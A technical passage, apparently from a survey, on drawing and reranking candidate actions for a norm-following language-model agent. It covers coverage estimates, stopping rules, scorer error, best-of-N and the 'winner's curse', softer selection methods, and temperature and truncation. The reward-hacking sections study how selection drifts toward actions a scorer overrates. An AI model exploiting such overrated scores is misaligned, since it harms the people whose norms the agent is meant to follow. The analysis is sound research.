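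This estimator works only if n is at least as large as k, so it cannot use 100 labelled candidates to estimate what a list of 1,000 would achieve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of forecasting coverage at larger k against 10,000 real attempts per problem. The most common method plots coverage on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. It did badly, sometimes predicting success rates over 100%, partly because a power law may appear only at values of k that the data don't reach.

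Their own method assumes that p varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and finds the curve that best fits the observed counts of successes and failures. It then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over that curve. These forecasts were the most accurate across the maths, programming and jailbreaking data. They need one correction for norms, because a beta distribution puts no situations at exactly p = 0. The forecast therefore approaches 100% as k grows, even if some situations are dilemmas with no acceptable action.

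How a team should allocate its labelling depends on what it wants to estimate. To estimate the average p, it should add situations rather than draws. Bay and Yearick calculate from Brown and colleagues' data that 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information about a model's average success rate as one attempt at each of two problems. To forecast coverage for long lists, the team should concentrate on the hardest situations, because those determine coverage at that length. Kazdan and colleagues' procedure always makes its next attempt at the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts.

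### CALM and the length of ranked lists

The experiments above count correct answers to maths and programming problems. CALM, the generator behind the *Jiminy Cricket* agents, provides older evidence for an agent that has to act. Yao and colleagues built it in 2020 by training GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing text games. They then had it list commands at each point in expert walkthroughs of 28 games it had not seen, and compared each list with the full set of *admissible* commands. A command is admissible if the game understands it and it changes the game's state. Admissible commands can be cruel or useless, so the comparison measures only whether the agent can carry out its candidates.

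The 15 most probable commands included about 30% of the admissible ones. Doubling the list to 30 added about ten percentage points, while the share of listed commands that were admissible fell. A longer list therefore gave the agent more valid options but also more bad candidates to sort through. When a second model learned from game rewards to choose among the commands, list length affected scores as follows:

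| Commands on the list | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the maximum score | 5.6% | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.2% |

Ten commands were clearly too few. Yao and colleagues suggest that the top ten were mostly simple commands common to all games, such as "east", while more specific commands such as "open case with key" ranked lower. The differences between 20, 30 and 40 commands are too small to interpret, since the study ran most of these versions only once. The best number of commands also varied from game to game.

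The coverage formula does not apply to these lists because CALM generated them with *beam search* rather than random sampling. Beam search builds commands one token at a time and keeps the 40 most probable partial commands at each stage, so the same situation always produces the same list. A command that ranks 31st never appears in a list of 30, whereas random sampling would occasionally produce it. But beam search never lists the same command twice.

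The lists also contained commands for better play than the agent settled on. Averaged over the games, its best score during training was 14.7% of the maximum, but its final score was 9.4%, so it had not learned to choose those commands consistently.

### Deciding when to stop drawing

If p varies a lot between situations, an agent with a fixed N keeps drawing long after it has a good candidate in easy situations and stops too soon in hard ones. Researchers have developed rules for deciding after each draw whether to make another.

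#### Drawing until the list is probably good enough

*Conformal prediction* is a family of statistical methods that produce a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including a correct one. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, adapted it to language models, which have far too many possible outputs to list. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw a response from the generator.
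2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below one threshold, or if its similarity to a response already in the set is above another.
3. Otherwise add it to the set, and calculate a confidence score for the set as a whole.
4. Stop if the confidence score passes a third threshold, or if the number of draws has reached a fixed maximum. If not, return to step 1.

The confidence score can simply be the number of draws so far. If p were known and the same in every situation, the right threshold for that score would be the N from the formula above. Since p is unknown, the method sets all three thresholds by trial on a calibration set, which consists of example situations in which someone can label the responses.

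For each combination of thresholds, the method runs the procedure on every example and counts the misses, meaning the final sets with no acceptable response. It then tests whether the count is so low that it is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the user will tolerate misses in 10% of situations and there are 200 examples. A combination whose true miss rate was 10% would average 20 misses, and would produce 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. So 12 misses are good evidence that the true rate is below 10%, but 14 are not, because 14 or fewer would occur about 9% of the time. The method makes the test stricter to allow for the number of combinations it tries. From the combinations that pass, it picks the one that best combines small final sets with few unnecessary draws.

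The calibration guarantees, with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%, that the thresholds' miss rate on new situations is within the tolerance. In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 draws each, the average miss rate stayed within the target.

Three features of the method could cause problems for an agent that follows norms. First, Quach and colleagues estimate a response's quality from the generator's own probabilities, which could discard the rare acceptable action the agent needs. A norm scorer's rating would be safer. Second, the guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, so the method could meet a 10% tolerance even if it found no acceptable action in any hard case. Third, the guarantee assumes that situations are independent. Quach and colleagues exclude multi-turn conversations for this reason, and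 an agent's steps depend on each other in the same way.

The method also cannot create acceptable candidates. With p = 0.02 and a maximum of 20 draws, coverage is 33%, and no choice of thresholds can raise it. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns nothing. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) found that guarantees generally failed when the target miss rate was below a certain floor and held above it. This floor exists because some lists contain no acceptable answer, and it depends on the number of draws. *SAFER* (2025) therefore calibrates the number of draws first, and abstains if even the largest number allowed cannot meet the target.

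Another approach is to add a label to the set that means "the right answer may not be here". *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) compared ways of deciding when to add it to sets drawn from 50 sampled answers. One method added it to every set in 24 of the 29 test settings, which is too often to be useful as a warning. A learned detector added it 46% of the time. The paper notes that the label makes the output more honest but doesn't make correct answers more frequent.

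#### Drawing until another draw isn't worth its cost

The second kind of rule compares the likely benefit of another draw with its price. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each draw as opening a box that costs c and contains a reward v. The agent may stop at any time and keep the best reward so far. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem, known as *Pandora's box*, in the 1970s for the case where the distribution of rewards is known. The solution uses a threshold τ, the *fair cap*, at which the expected improvement from one more box equals its cost:

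E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

If the best reward so far is below τ, another draw is worth more than it costs. Otherwise the agent should stop.

The rule is simple when an acceptable action is worth 1 and an unacceptable one is worth 0. The expected improvement is then p × (1 − τ), so τ = 1 − c/p. The agent should draw until it finds an acceptable action if c is smaller than p, and should not draw at all if c is larger. For example, if an acceptable action is worth 1,000 times the value given up on each draw, the agent should sample as long as p is above 0.001.

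If the agent knew p, a run of failures would never be a reason to stop, because the next draw would be as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, the agent doesn't know p, and each failure is evidence that p is low. By the 3/N rule, p could plausibly be above 0.001 until about 3,000 draws have failed, and an agent that assumes the highest plausible p would continue until then.

Kalayci and colleagues build the same kind of optimism into an algorithm for scores that vary continuously:

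1. Draw a minimum number of responses and score each one.
2. Take the scores above the median and fit a curve to them, to estimate how often even higher scores will occur.
3. From a cautious version of this estimate, work out the score that only 1% of the generator's responses would exceed, and use it as a benchmark. Convert every score to a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means at least as good as the benchmark.
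4. From an optimistic version of the estimate, calculate the fair cap.
5. Stop if the best response so far reaches the fair cap. Otherwise draw another and repeat from step 2.

A variant replaces the fair cap with a fixed target, such as 90% of the benchmark value, for users who find it hard to decide how much improvement justifies another draw. On 200 prompts, with four generators and two scoring models, this variant matched the quality of ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer draws when the target was about 75% or higher.

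The saving is useful, but the benchmark is a problem for norms because it is relative to the generator. If p is 0.001, then nine out of ten responses in the generator's top 1% are unacceptable, even if the scorer ranks them perfectly. The algorithm can therefore reach its benchmark and stop before it has sampled an acceptable one. An agent that must follow a norm needs an absolute standard, such as a minimum score that reliably separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

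Any such standard relies on the scorer, whose mistakes matter more as the list grows. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, 2026) found that on school maths problems, the selected candidate's score kept rising with N while its accuracy peaked and then fell. They propose choosing N from records of real outcomes, not scores, and drawing a single response when the records don't show a reliable benefit from drawing more.

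## Why rare acceptable actions demand a more accurate scorer

A longer list of candidates gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. When acceptable actions are rare, even a scorer with a small error rate can approve more unacceptable actions than acceptable ones, because it has many more unacceptable ones to judge.

### How many approved actions are acceptable

Suppose the scorer gives each candidate a yes or a no. Its *true-pass rate*, t, is the share of acceptable actions that it approves, and f is its false-pass rate. A single draw is an acceptable action that passes with probability pt, and an unacceptable one that passes with probability (1 − p)f. So the share of approved candidates that are acceptable is

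pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The scorer's precision is the share of the actions it approves that are acceptable. Suppose 1% of the model's proposed actions are acceptable (p = 0.01), and the scorer approves 95% of acceptable actions (t = 0.95) and 5% of unacceptable ones (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 draws, 100 are acceptable, and the scorer approves 95 of them. It also approves 495 of the 9,900 unacceptable ones. Only 95 of the 590 approved actions are acceptable, or 16%, even though the scorer judges 95% of each kind correctly.

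| Proposal rate p | Precision with t = 0.95, f = 0.05 | f needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.56% |
| 0.02 | 28% | 0.22% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.11% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.011% |

Drawing more candidates doesn't change any term in the formula. Suppose the agent executes a random approved candidate and does nothing if none passes. At p = 0.01, going from 10 draws to 100 raises its chance of executing an acceptable action from 7% to 16%, and its chance of executing an unacceptable one from 38% to 84%. Coverage at 100 draws is 63%, so most lists contain an acceptable action, but the agent's chance of executing one stays at 16% however many more candidates it draws.

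Approving more of the acceptable actions hardly helps either, since even t = 1 gives a precision of only 17%. Reaching 90% requires f to fall to about 0.1%, nearly fifty times lower than in the example. To confirm a rate this low by the 3/N rule, a team would need about 3,000 candidates labelled unacceptable, with no false passes among them. Those candidates should come from the generator itself, because a scorer that reliably rejects obviously wrong actions may still approve near misses such as James's short walk.

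Requiring approval from a second scorer could help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both scorers had t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, precision would rise from 16% to 78%. But scorers trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes, and running the same scorer twice adds little. Another remedy is to raise p. In the table, raising it from 1% to 20% lifts precision to 83% with no change to the scorer.

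Whether 16% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If an acceptable action is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and an unacceptable action is worth −c, then acting on an approval is better on average than doing nothing only if c is below 0.19. Few norms are worth enforcing if breaking them does less than a fifth as much harm as an acceptable action does good.

### Programs that pass weak tests

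Programming offers a clean test of this arithmetic. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines short Python programs that language models wrote for two benchmarks. Each task came with a few basic tests, which acted as the scorer, and a much larger set, which supplied the true labels. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

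Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. A lower p would produce this pattern even if f were the same. These errors also limit resampling, because a model that keeps trying until a program passes can't be right more often than its passing programs are. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o.

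Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong program that passed. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation. At high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts. These models are old, and current ones would fail far fewer of these tasks, but the same calculation applies wherever p is low.

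Extra attempts can do harm even when p, t and f are the same on every attempt at a task, because some tasks are harder than others. In a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58% of tasks as easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest as hard, with p = 0.13. Correct programs always pass, and so do a quarter of wrong ones. By the formula above, precision is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Most easy tasks end with the first attempt, so later attempts are mainly at hard tasks. A program that passes is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the language model should stop after two attempts.

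An agent that keeps drawing actions until one passes has the same problem. An approval after 50 rejections is less trustworthy than one on the first draw, because p is probably low.

### A limit for any method of selection

Many scorers give graded scores rather than a yes or no, and using those scores more cleverly might give better results. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how well any selection method could perform with an imperfect scorer. In their framework, each action has a true reward, which the scorer estimates. The scorer's error, ε², is the average squared difference between the estimated and true rewards over the generator's draws. *Regret* is the average true reward of a comparison strategy minus that of the method under study.

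How much regret is unavoidable depends on how far the comparison strategy departs from the generator. Huang and colleagues measure this with the *coverage coefficient*. If the strategy chooses action a with probability π(a), then

C = average of π(a) / G(a | s), over the actions the strategy chooses

Despite its name, a high coefficient is bad: it means that the generator rarely proposes what the strategy would do.

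For norms, a natural comparison is the generator restricted to acceptable actions. This strategy keeps the relative frequencies of those actions and scales their probabilities to total 1, so π(a) = G(a | s)/p. The ratio π(a)/G(a | s) is then 1/p for every action it chooses, so C = 1/p. No strategy that always chooses acceptable actions has a lower coefficient. A strategy that always chose a single wording of a long leashed walk would have a much higher one.

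Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method, there are a true reward, a scorer with error of at most ε² and a comparison strategy with a coefficient of at most C such that

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

The result holds when C is at least 16 (p of at most about 6%) and no greater than the largest coefficient any strategy could have with that generator. If p = 0.01 and ε² = 0.01, then C is 100 and the bound is ¼ × √(100 × 0.01) = 0.25.

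A useless scorer can achieve an ε² of 0.01. Suppose acceptable actions have a true reward of 1 and all others 0. A scorer that gives every candidate 0 is wrong only about the acceptable ones, so its ε² equals p, which is 0.01 here. A useful scorer therefore needs an ε² that is small compared with p. Since C = 1/p, the bound depends on ε²/p, so if the proposal rate halves, the scorer's squared error must also halve to keep the same bound. At p = 0.01, lowering the bound to 0.05 would require an ε² of 0.0004.

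This is a worst-case result. The proof uses a scorer that gives everything 0, then picks true rewards that make the chosen method perform badly, and those rewards need not be 0 or 1. So 0.25 doesn't mean that a norm reranker with these numbers will fail a quarter of the time. It could do much better if the scorer's errors fell on candidates that never rank first, or much worse if the scorer were the useless one above.

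### Why best-of-N can get worse with more draws

Huang and colleagues also bound the regret of best-of-N itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the restricted generator as the comparison, the bound is roughly

e^(−pN) + √(N × ε²)

for N of at least 1/p, ignoring constant factors. The first term is close to the probability that a list has no acceptable candidate, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term grows with N because best-of-N can make an action up to N times as likely as the generator does. If the scorer badly overrates a rare action, a short list will seldom contain it, but a long list usually will, and it will win.

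In an invented example, acceptable actions make up 1% of draws and score 0.9. Another 0.1% are unacceptable actions that the scorer wrongly gives a perfect 1, and everything else scores 0. For James, the wrongly scored actions might be six-hour runs on a leash in the midday heat, which follow the leash rule and are certain to tire the dog out.

| Draws N | 10 | 100 | 240 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
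| Coverage | 10% | 63% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Best-of-N picks an acceptable action | 9% | 57% | 72% | 37% | 5% |

The scorer's false-pass rate here is about 0.1%, the level that gives 90% precision. An agent that took the first candidate scoring above 0.5 would be right 91% of the time, no matter how many candidates it had to draw. Best-of-N does worse on long lists because it always picks the candidate with the highest score, and in this example the highest scores are mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this effect the *winner's curse*, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated most.

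The reverse can also happen. For one school maths problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four scorers gave to correct and incorrect answers. With the best scorer, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so best-of-N would always pick a correct answer from a long enough list. The result for long lists depends on which kind of candidate gets the very highest scores, and a scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

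Ordinary disagreement between human labellers may be enough to make best-of-N results decline as the number of candidates grows. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the scorer's training labels were wrong, about the rate at which people disagree over which of two responses is better. Best-of-N results got worse beyond 16 candidates. People disagree about norms too, so a norm scorer may well learn from labels that are just as noisy.

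Best-of-N can still be a good method at the right N. When the true reward is yes or no, Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal if N is around (1/p) × log(1/ε). In the invented example, this gives about 340, not far from the best value of 240. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also favours best-of-N for graded rewards, when performance is measured by how often the chosen response beats the comparison response. But that measure ignores the size of each loss, so it counts a serious harm the same as a slightly worse choice. An agent also rarely knows p or ε, so it usually can't calculate the right N.

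### Limiting the influence of the top score

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the number of draws from the trust placed in high scores. A setting called β controls the trust, and a larger β means more caution. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, score − λ) over the candidates equals β.
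3. Go through the candidates in order. Accept each one with probability (score − λ) / (maximum possible score − λ), or zero if its score is below the cutoff.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return a fresh draw.

A candidate with a top score is likely to be accepted when its turn comes, but another candidate may be accepted first. The algorithm therefore can't make any action more than about 1/β times as likely as the generator does, even with unlimited draws, whereas best-of-N has no such cap as N grows.

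In the invented example, β = 0.003 puts the cutoff at about 0.64. Given enough draws, the algorithm then returns an acceptable action 88% of the time and an overrated one 12%. But β has to suit the situation. At 0.02, nearly half of the chosen actions are ordinary unacceptable ones, because the algorithm barely uses the scores. At 0.0001, it returns only overrated actions.

With the right β, about √(ε²/C), the algorithm's regret is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound. Drawing more candidates can't make the results worse than this guarantee, though results that start out better than guaranteed may decline slightly. An agent usually doesn't know ε and C, which it needs to set β exactly. The algorithm also can't use information that the scores don't contain. If a scorer gives only yes or no, all approved candidates tie, and at p = 0.01, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, no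 way of choosing among them has more than a 16% chance of picking an acceptable one.

#### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder competition maths (MATH) and college questions in maths and chemistry (MMLU). They used five small generators and four scorers. For each question they sampled about 20,000 answers at temperature 1, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from these to measure how accuracy changed with N.

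With the weakest scorer on GSM8K, best-of-N's accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the score of the chosen answer kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose steadily. The table lists the scorers from smallest to largest and shows results at N = 8,192 for one generator, Mistral-7B, as percentage changes from its accuracy with a single draw.

| Scorer | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
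|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| Armo-RM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With the weakest scorer, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers was worse than choosing one at random, and the new, more cautious algorithm avoided this loss. With the strongest scorer, it was somewhat less accurate than best-of-N. The comparison also gave the new algorithm an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned its parameter β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed about equally, as the theory predicts for answers that are simply right or wrong. A trial on open-ended requests was too noisy to show which was better.

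#### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a simpler way to soften the choice. The agent picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(κ × score). At κ = 0 the scores have no effect, and as κ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softening helps most when the scorer is poor.

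Setting κ is hard when acceptable actions are rare, because 99 unacceptable candidates can together outweigh one acceptable candidate even if each has only a small chance of being selected. On very long lists in the invented example, reranking with κ = 2 selects an acceptable action only 6% of the time, mostly because it picks ordinary unacceptable actions. At κ = 50 the rate is also 6%, but because reranking picks actions that the scorer overrates. The best setting, around 9, gives 78%.

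*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robots, using scores for both safety and task progress. This is closer to scoring by norms than maths is. Without selection, the robot-control model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings, applied to 75 candidates, raised that share by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting lost most of that gain. No setting was best on both of the study's measures for every type of scorer error, and the paper describes the method as a modest mitigation.

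### Keeping only frequent candidates

Another defence is to ignore rare candidates. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose counting how often each response appears among the N draws, discarding any whose share is below a threshold α, and choosing the highest-scoring response that remains. They reason that a response the generator seldom writes was probably also rare in the scorer's training data, so its score is less reliable.

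If a scorer's average squared error is at most ε², its squared error on any response that makes up at least a share α of the draws can't exceed ε²/α, because a larger error on that response alone would push the average above ε². With ε² = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, the scorer can be off by at most 0.1 on any such response, but it could be completely wrong about a response that appears once in 10,000 draws.

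Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on maths problems with a small generator, Qwen3-4B. On 500 competition problems with 500 draws each, best-of-N got 83.6% right, taking the most common answer got 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. On a harder set of problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose from 100 to 2,000, but Best-of-Majority showed no significant decline.

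The same filter can remove the action an agent needs. In the invented example, with 2,000 draws and α = 0.005, a response must appear at least ten times to survive. If the acceptable 1% are all the same action, it almost always survives and the overrated 0.1% almost never do, so the method works nearly perfectly. At α = 0.015, another value that Di and colleagues tried, the acceptable action survives only about 2% of the time. More draws make this worse. With only 100 draws, the action would survive 26% of the time, because it could appear the required two times by chance.

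The theory behind Best-of-Majority sets α, the filter's frequency cutoff, at three quarters of the best response's probability. For an acceptable action with a 1% probability, the cutoff is 0.0075, but to set it an agent would have to know that the action exists and how often the generator writes it. The filter also helps only if the scorer's worst mistakes are rarer than the acceptable action. If an overrated action were more common, the filter could remove the acceptable action and keep the overrated one.

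Counting is also harder for actions than for maths answers. Di and colleagues group mathematically equal answers and average the scores within each group, assuming that each problem has a single best answer. A norm may allow many different actions, and if five of them make up 0.2% of draws each, a threshold of 0.5% will usually remove them all. Broader groups would avoid this but could combine actions that differ in important ways. For James, a group containing every kind of walk would easily pass the threshold, but its average score would not distinguish long leashed walks from walks off the leash.

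## Temperature, truncation and diverse decoding

If the generator proposes acceptable actions more often, the agent needs fewer draws and the scorer has fewer bad candidates to reject. *Decoding*, the procedure that turns the generator's probabilities into text, is the easiest thing to change because it requires no retraining and no new prompt. Some decoding settings make rare actions more likely, while others, including common defaults, make them impossible.

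### What temperature does to a rare action

At each step, a language model gives every token a score called a *logit* and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature, T, divides the logits before this conversion. The effect is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T) + …)

Suppose a generator can propose four actions that differ in a single word. Their probabilities are 0.90, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.005, and only the last is acceptable.

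| Temperature | First | Second | Third | Fourth (acceptable) | Draws for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.968 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | about 5,150 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 598 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.049 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.093 | 31 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the acceptable action almost ten times as likely and cuts the number of draws needed to find it by the same factor. It also makes the scorer's approvals more reliable. If a scorer approves 95% of acceptable actions and 5% of unacceptable ones, then 9% of the actions it approves are acceptable at temperature 1, and 49% at temperature 2.

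Temperature never changes the order of the options at a single step, because raising probabilities to the same positive power keeps them in order. The m-th most likely option therefore can't have a probability above 1/m at any temperature, since the m − 1 options above it are each at least as likely. In the example, the fourth action can't exceed 25%, so a 95% chance of drawing it at least once takes at least 11 draws. A word ranked 50th can't exceed 2%, so the same chance takes at least 149 draws.

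Temperature can still change which of two whole actions is more likely, because it acts on each token separately. Suppose a sentence has two possible opening words, each with probability 0.5. Action A starts with the first and continues with a word that has probability 0.4 and competes with ten others at 0.06 each. Action B starts with the second and continues with a word that has probability 0.3 and competes with a single word at 0.7. At temperature 1, A is more likely, at 20% against 15%. At temperature 2, A falls to about 10% and B rises to about 20%, because A's second word loses probability to its ten less likely rivals, while B's gains probability from its more likely rival.

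### What truncation removes

Truncation can undo any gain from raising the temperature. In the four-action example, top-k with k = 3 removes the acceptable action at every temperature. Top-p at 0.95 removes it at temperature 1, where the first two actions have a combined probability of 0.97, and at temperature 2, where the first three have 0.951. Whenever the action is removed, its proposal rate is zero and no number of draws will find it. At temperatures just above 2.02, the action's probability exceeds 5% and top-p keeps it.

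These settings are ordinary. Bhandari and colleagues used top-p at 0.95 with temperature 1 for their computer-using agents. Emelin and colleagues used top-p at 0.9 for *Moral Stories*, which would leave only the first action in this example. In a longer action, truncation can exclude a token at any step, and excluding one is enough to rule out that wording.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different rule called *min-p*, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction b of the most likely token's probability. This cutoff rises with the model's confidence in its top token, so fewer tokens pass when the model is more confident. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a b between 0.05 and 0.1.

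In the example, the acceptable action is 1/180 as likely as the first at temperature 1, so min-p with b = 0.05 removes it. At temperature 2, the ratio is the square root of that, about 1/13, so min-p keeps the action. With b = 0.1, keeping the action requires a temperature of at least about 2.3.

This works only if the software applies temperature before it truncates. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, truncates first by default (La Rosa, 2026, *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*). Top-p and min-p then act on the original probabilities, so they remove the acceptable action at any temperature. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the main set of models La Rosa tested, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to expose the problem.

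Truncation rules offer less choice than their number suggests. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) observe in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that nearly all of them keep the top of the probability ranking and differ only in where they cut it off. To keep the token ranked 40th, such a rule must also keep the 39 above it.

### When high temperature ruins the text

The four-action example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose there are also 100,000 tokens that make no sense at this point in the sentence, each with a probability of one in a billion. Their combined probability is 0.01% at temperature 1, about 1% at 1.3, and 69% at 2. With these tokens included, temperature 2 raises the acceptable action's probability to only 1.5% instead of 4.9%, and most draws are nonsense.

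This gets worse as outputs get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a stray token, a 20-token action contains at least one about 18% of the time, and a 400-token answer does more than 98% of the time.

La Rosa measured how higher temperatures affect accuracy in thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered school maths problems and harder multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without truncation. On the multiple-choice questions, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. One of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, came out in 2026, so newer models can have the problem too.

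In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, but wrong answers did not become more common. La Rosa had another language model read a sample of these outputs, and it labelled every sampled Llama 3.1 8B output that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text. Those that hit the limit at 0.7 were coherent but too long. Most models lost less on the maths problems, whose answers were about half as long, so a one-sentence action may tolerate a higher temperature than a long chain of reasoning.

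A team can easily detect this kind of failure without moral labels by measuring the share of candidates that the agent's software can read as a command. If that share drops sharply, the team can lower the temperature or truncate more.

The common truncation rules also fail at much higher temperatures. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell to nearly zero at temperature 10 with top-k, top-p and min-p. Their own rule, Min-k, sorts the logits and cuts the list at the steepest drop, giving more weight to drops near the top. Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, which doesn't move the steepest drop, so Min-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature. This prevents the collapse, but it also means that changing the temperature can't recover an acceptable action that needs a token below the cut.

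### The dispute over min-p

With the 100,000 stray tokens included, min-p at temperature 2 and b = 0.05 keeps the four sensible options, removes all the stray tokens and restores the acceptable action to 4.9%. Top-p at 0.95 has to keep about 93,000 stray tokens to reach 95% of the probability. Researchers disagree about whether min-p has this advantage in practice.

Nguyen and colleagues tested several samplers on Mistral 7B, a small language model. On school maths problems, its accuracy was:

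| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At temperature 1.5, min-p scored far higher than top-p, but only about half what either method scored at 0.7. On four-option graduate-level science questions at temperature 3, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p under 1%. Min-p evidently kept the model's answers readable, but they were no more accurate than guessing, which would score 25%.

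Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate sets of three short stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. At temperature 1 and the looser truncation settings, min-p's stories averaged 8.02 for quality and 7.74 for diversity, compared with 7.67 and 7.04 for top-p. They concluded that min-p was better on both measures.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed these ratings and found that the original paper had left out the third of them that covered sampling without truncation. Those stories had averaged 7.96 and 7.66 at temperature 1, almost the same as min-p's. Five of twelve comparisons between min-p and the other two methods favoured min-p at the usual significance level, but only one did after correcting for the twelve tests.

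The critics also repeated the maths test on a larger scale, with nine models in two versions each, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When every sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings to their paper and ran a second study with human raters, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p came out ahead in that study only under conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues also defend comparing samplers at a fixed temperature, arguing that users often pick a temperature first.

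The critics have the better case against the general claim that min-p improves quality and diversity, but min-p does help at high temperatures. La Rosa's results explain how both sides can have sound data. Truncation repairs damage from high temperature, so it helps little when there is no damage. On six models that kept their accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation method had a clear advantage over plain sampling. On the fragile models at 1.3, every method helped, and the best one for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

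All of these comparisons measured accuracy or people's opinions of stories. None measured how often a list contains a rare acceptable answer, though a reranking agent would raise the temperature only to make that more likely.

### Temperature and coverage

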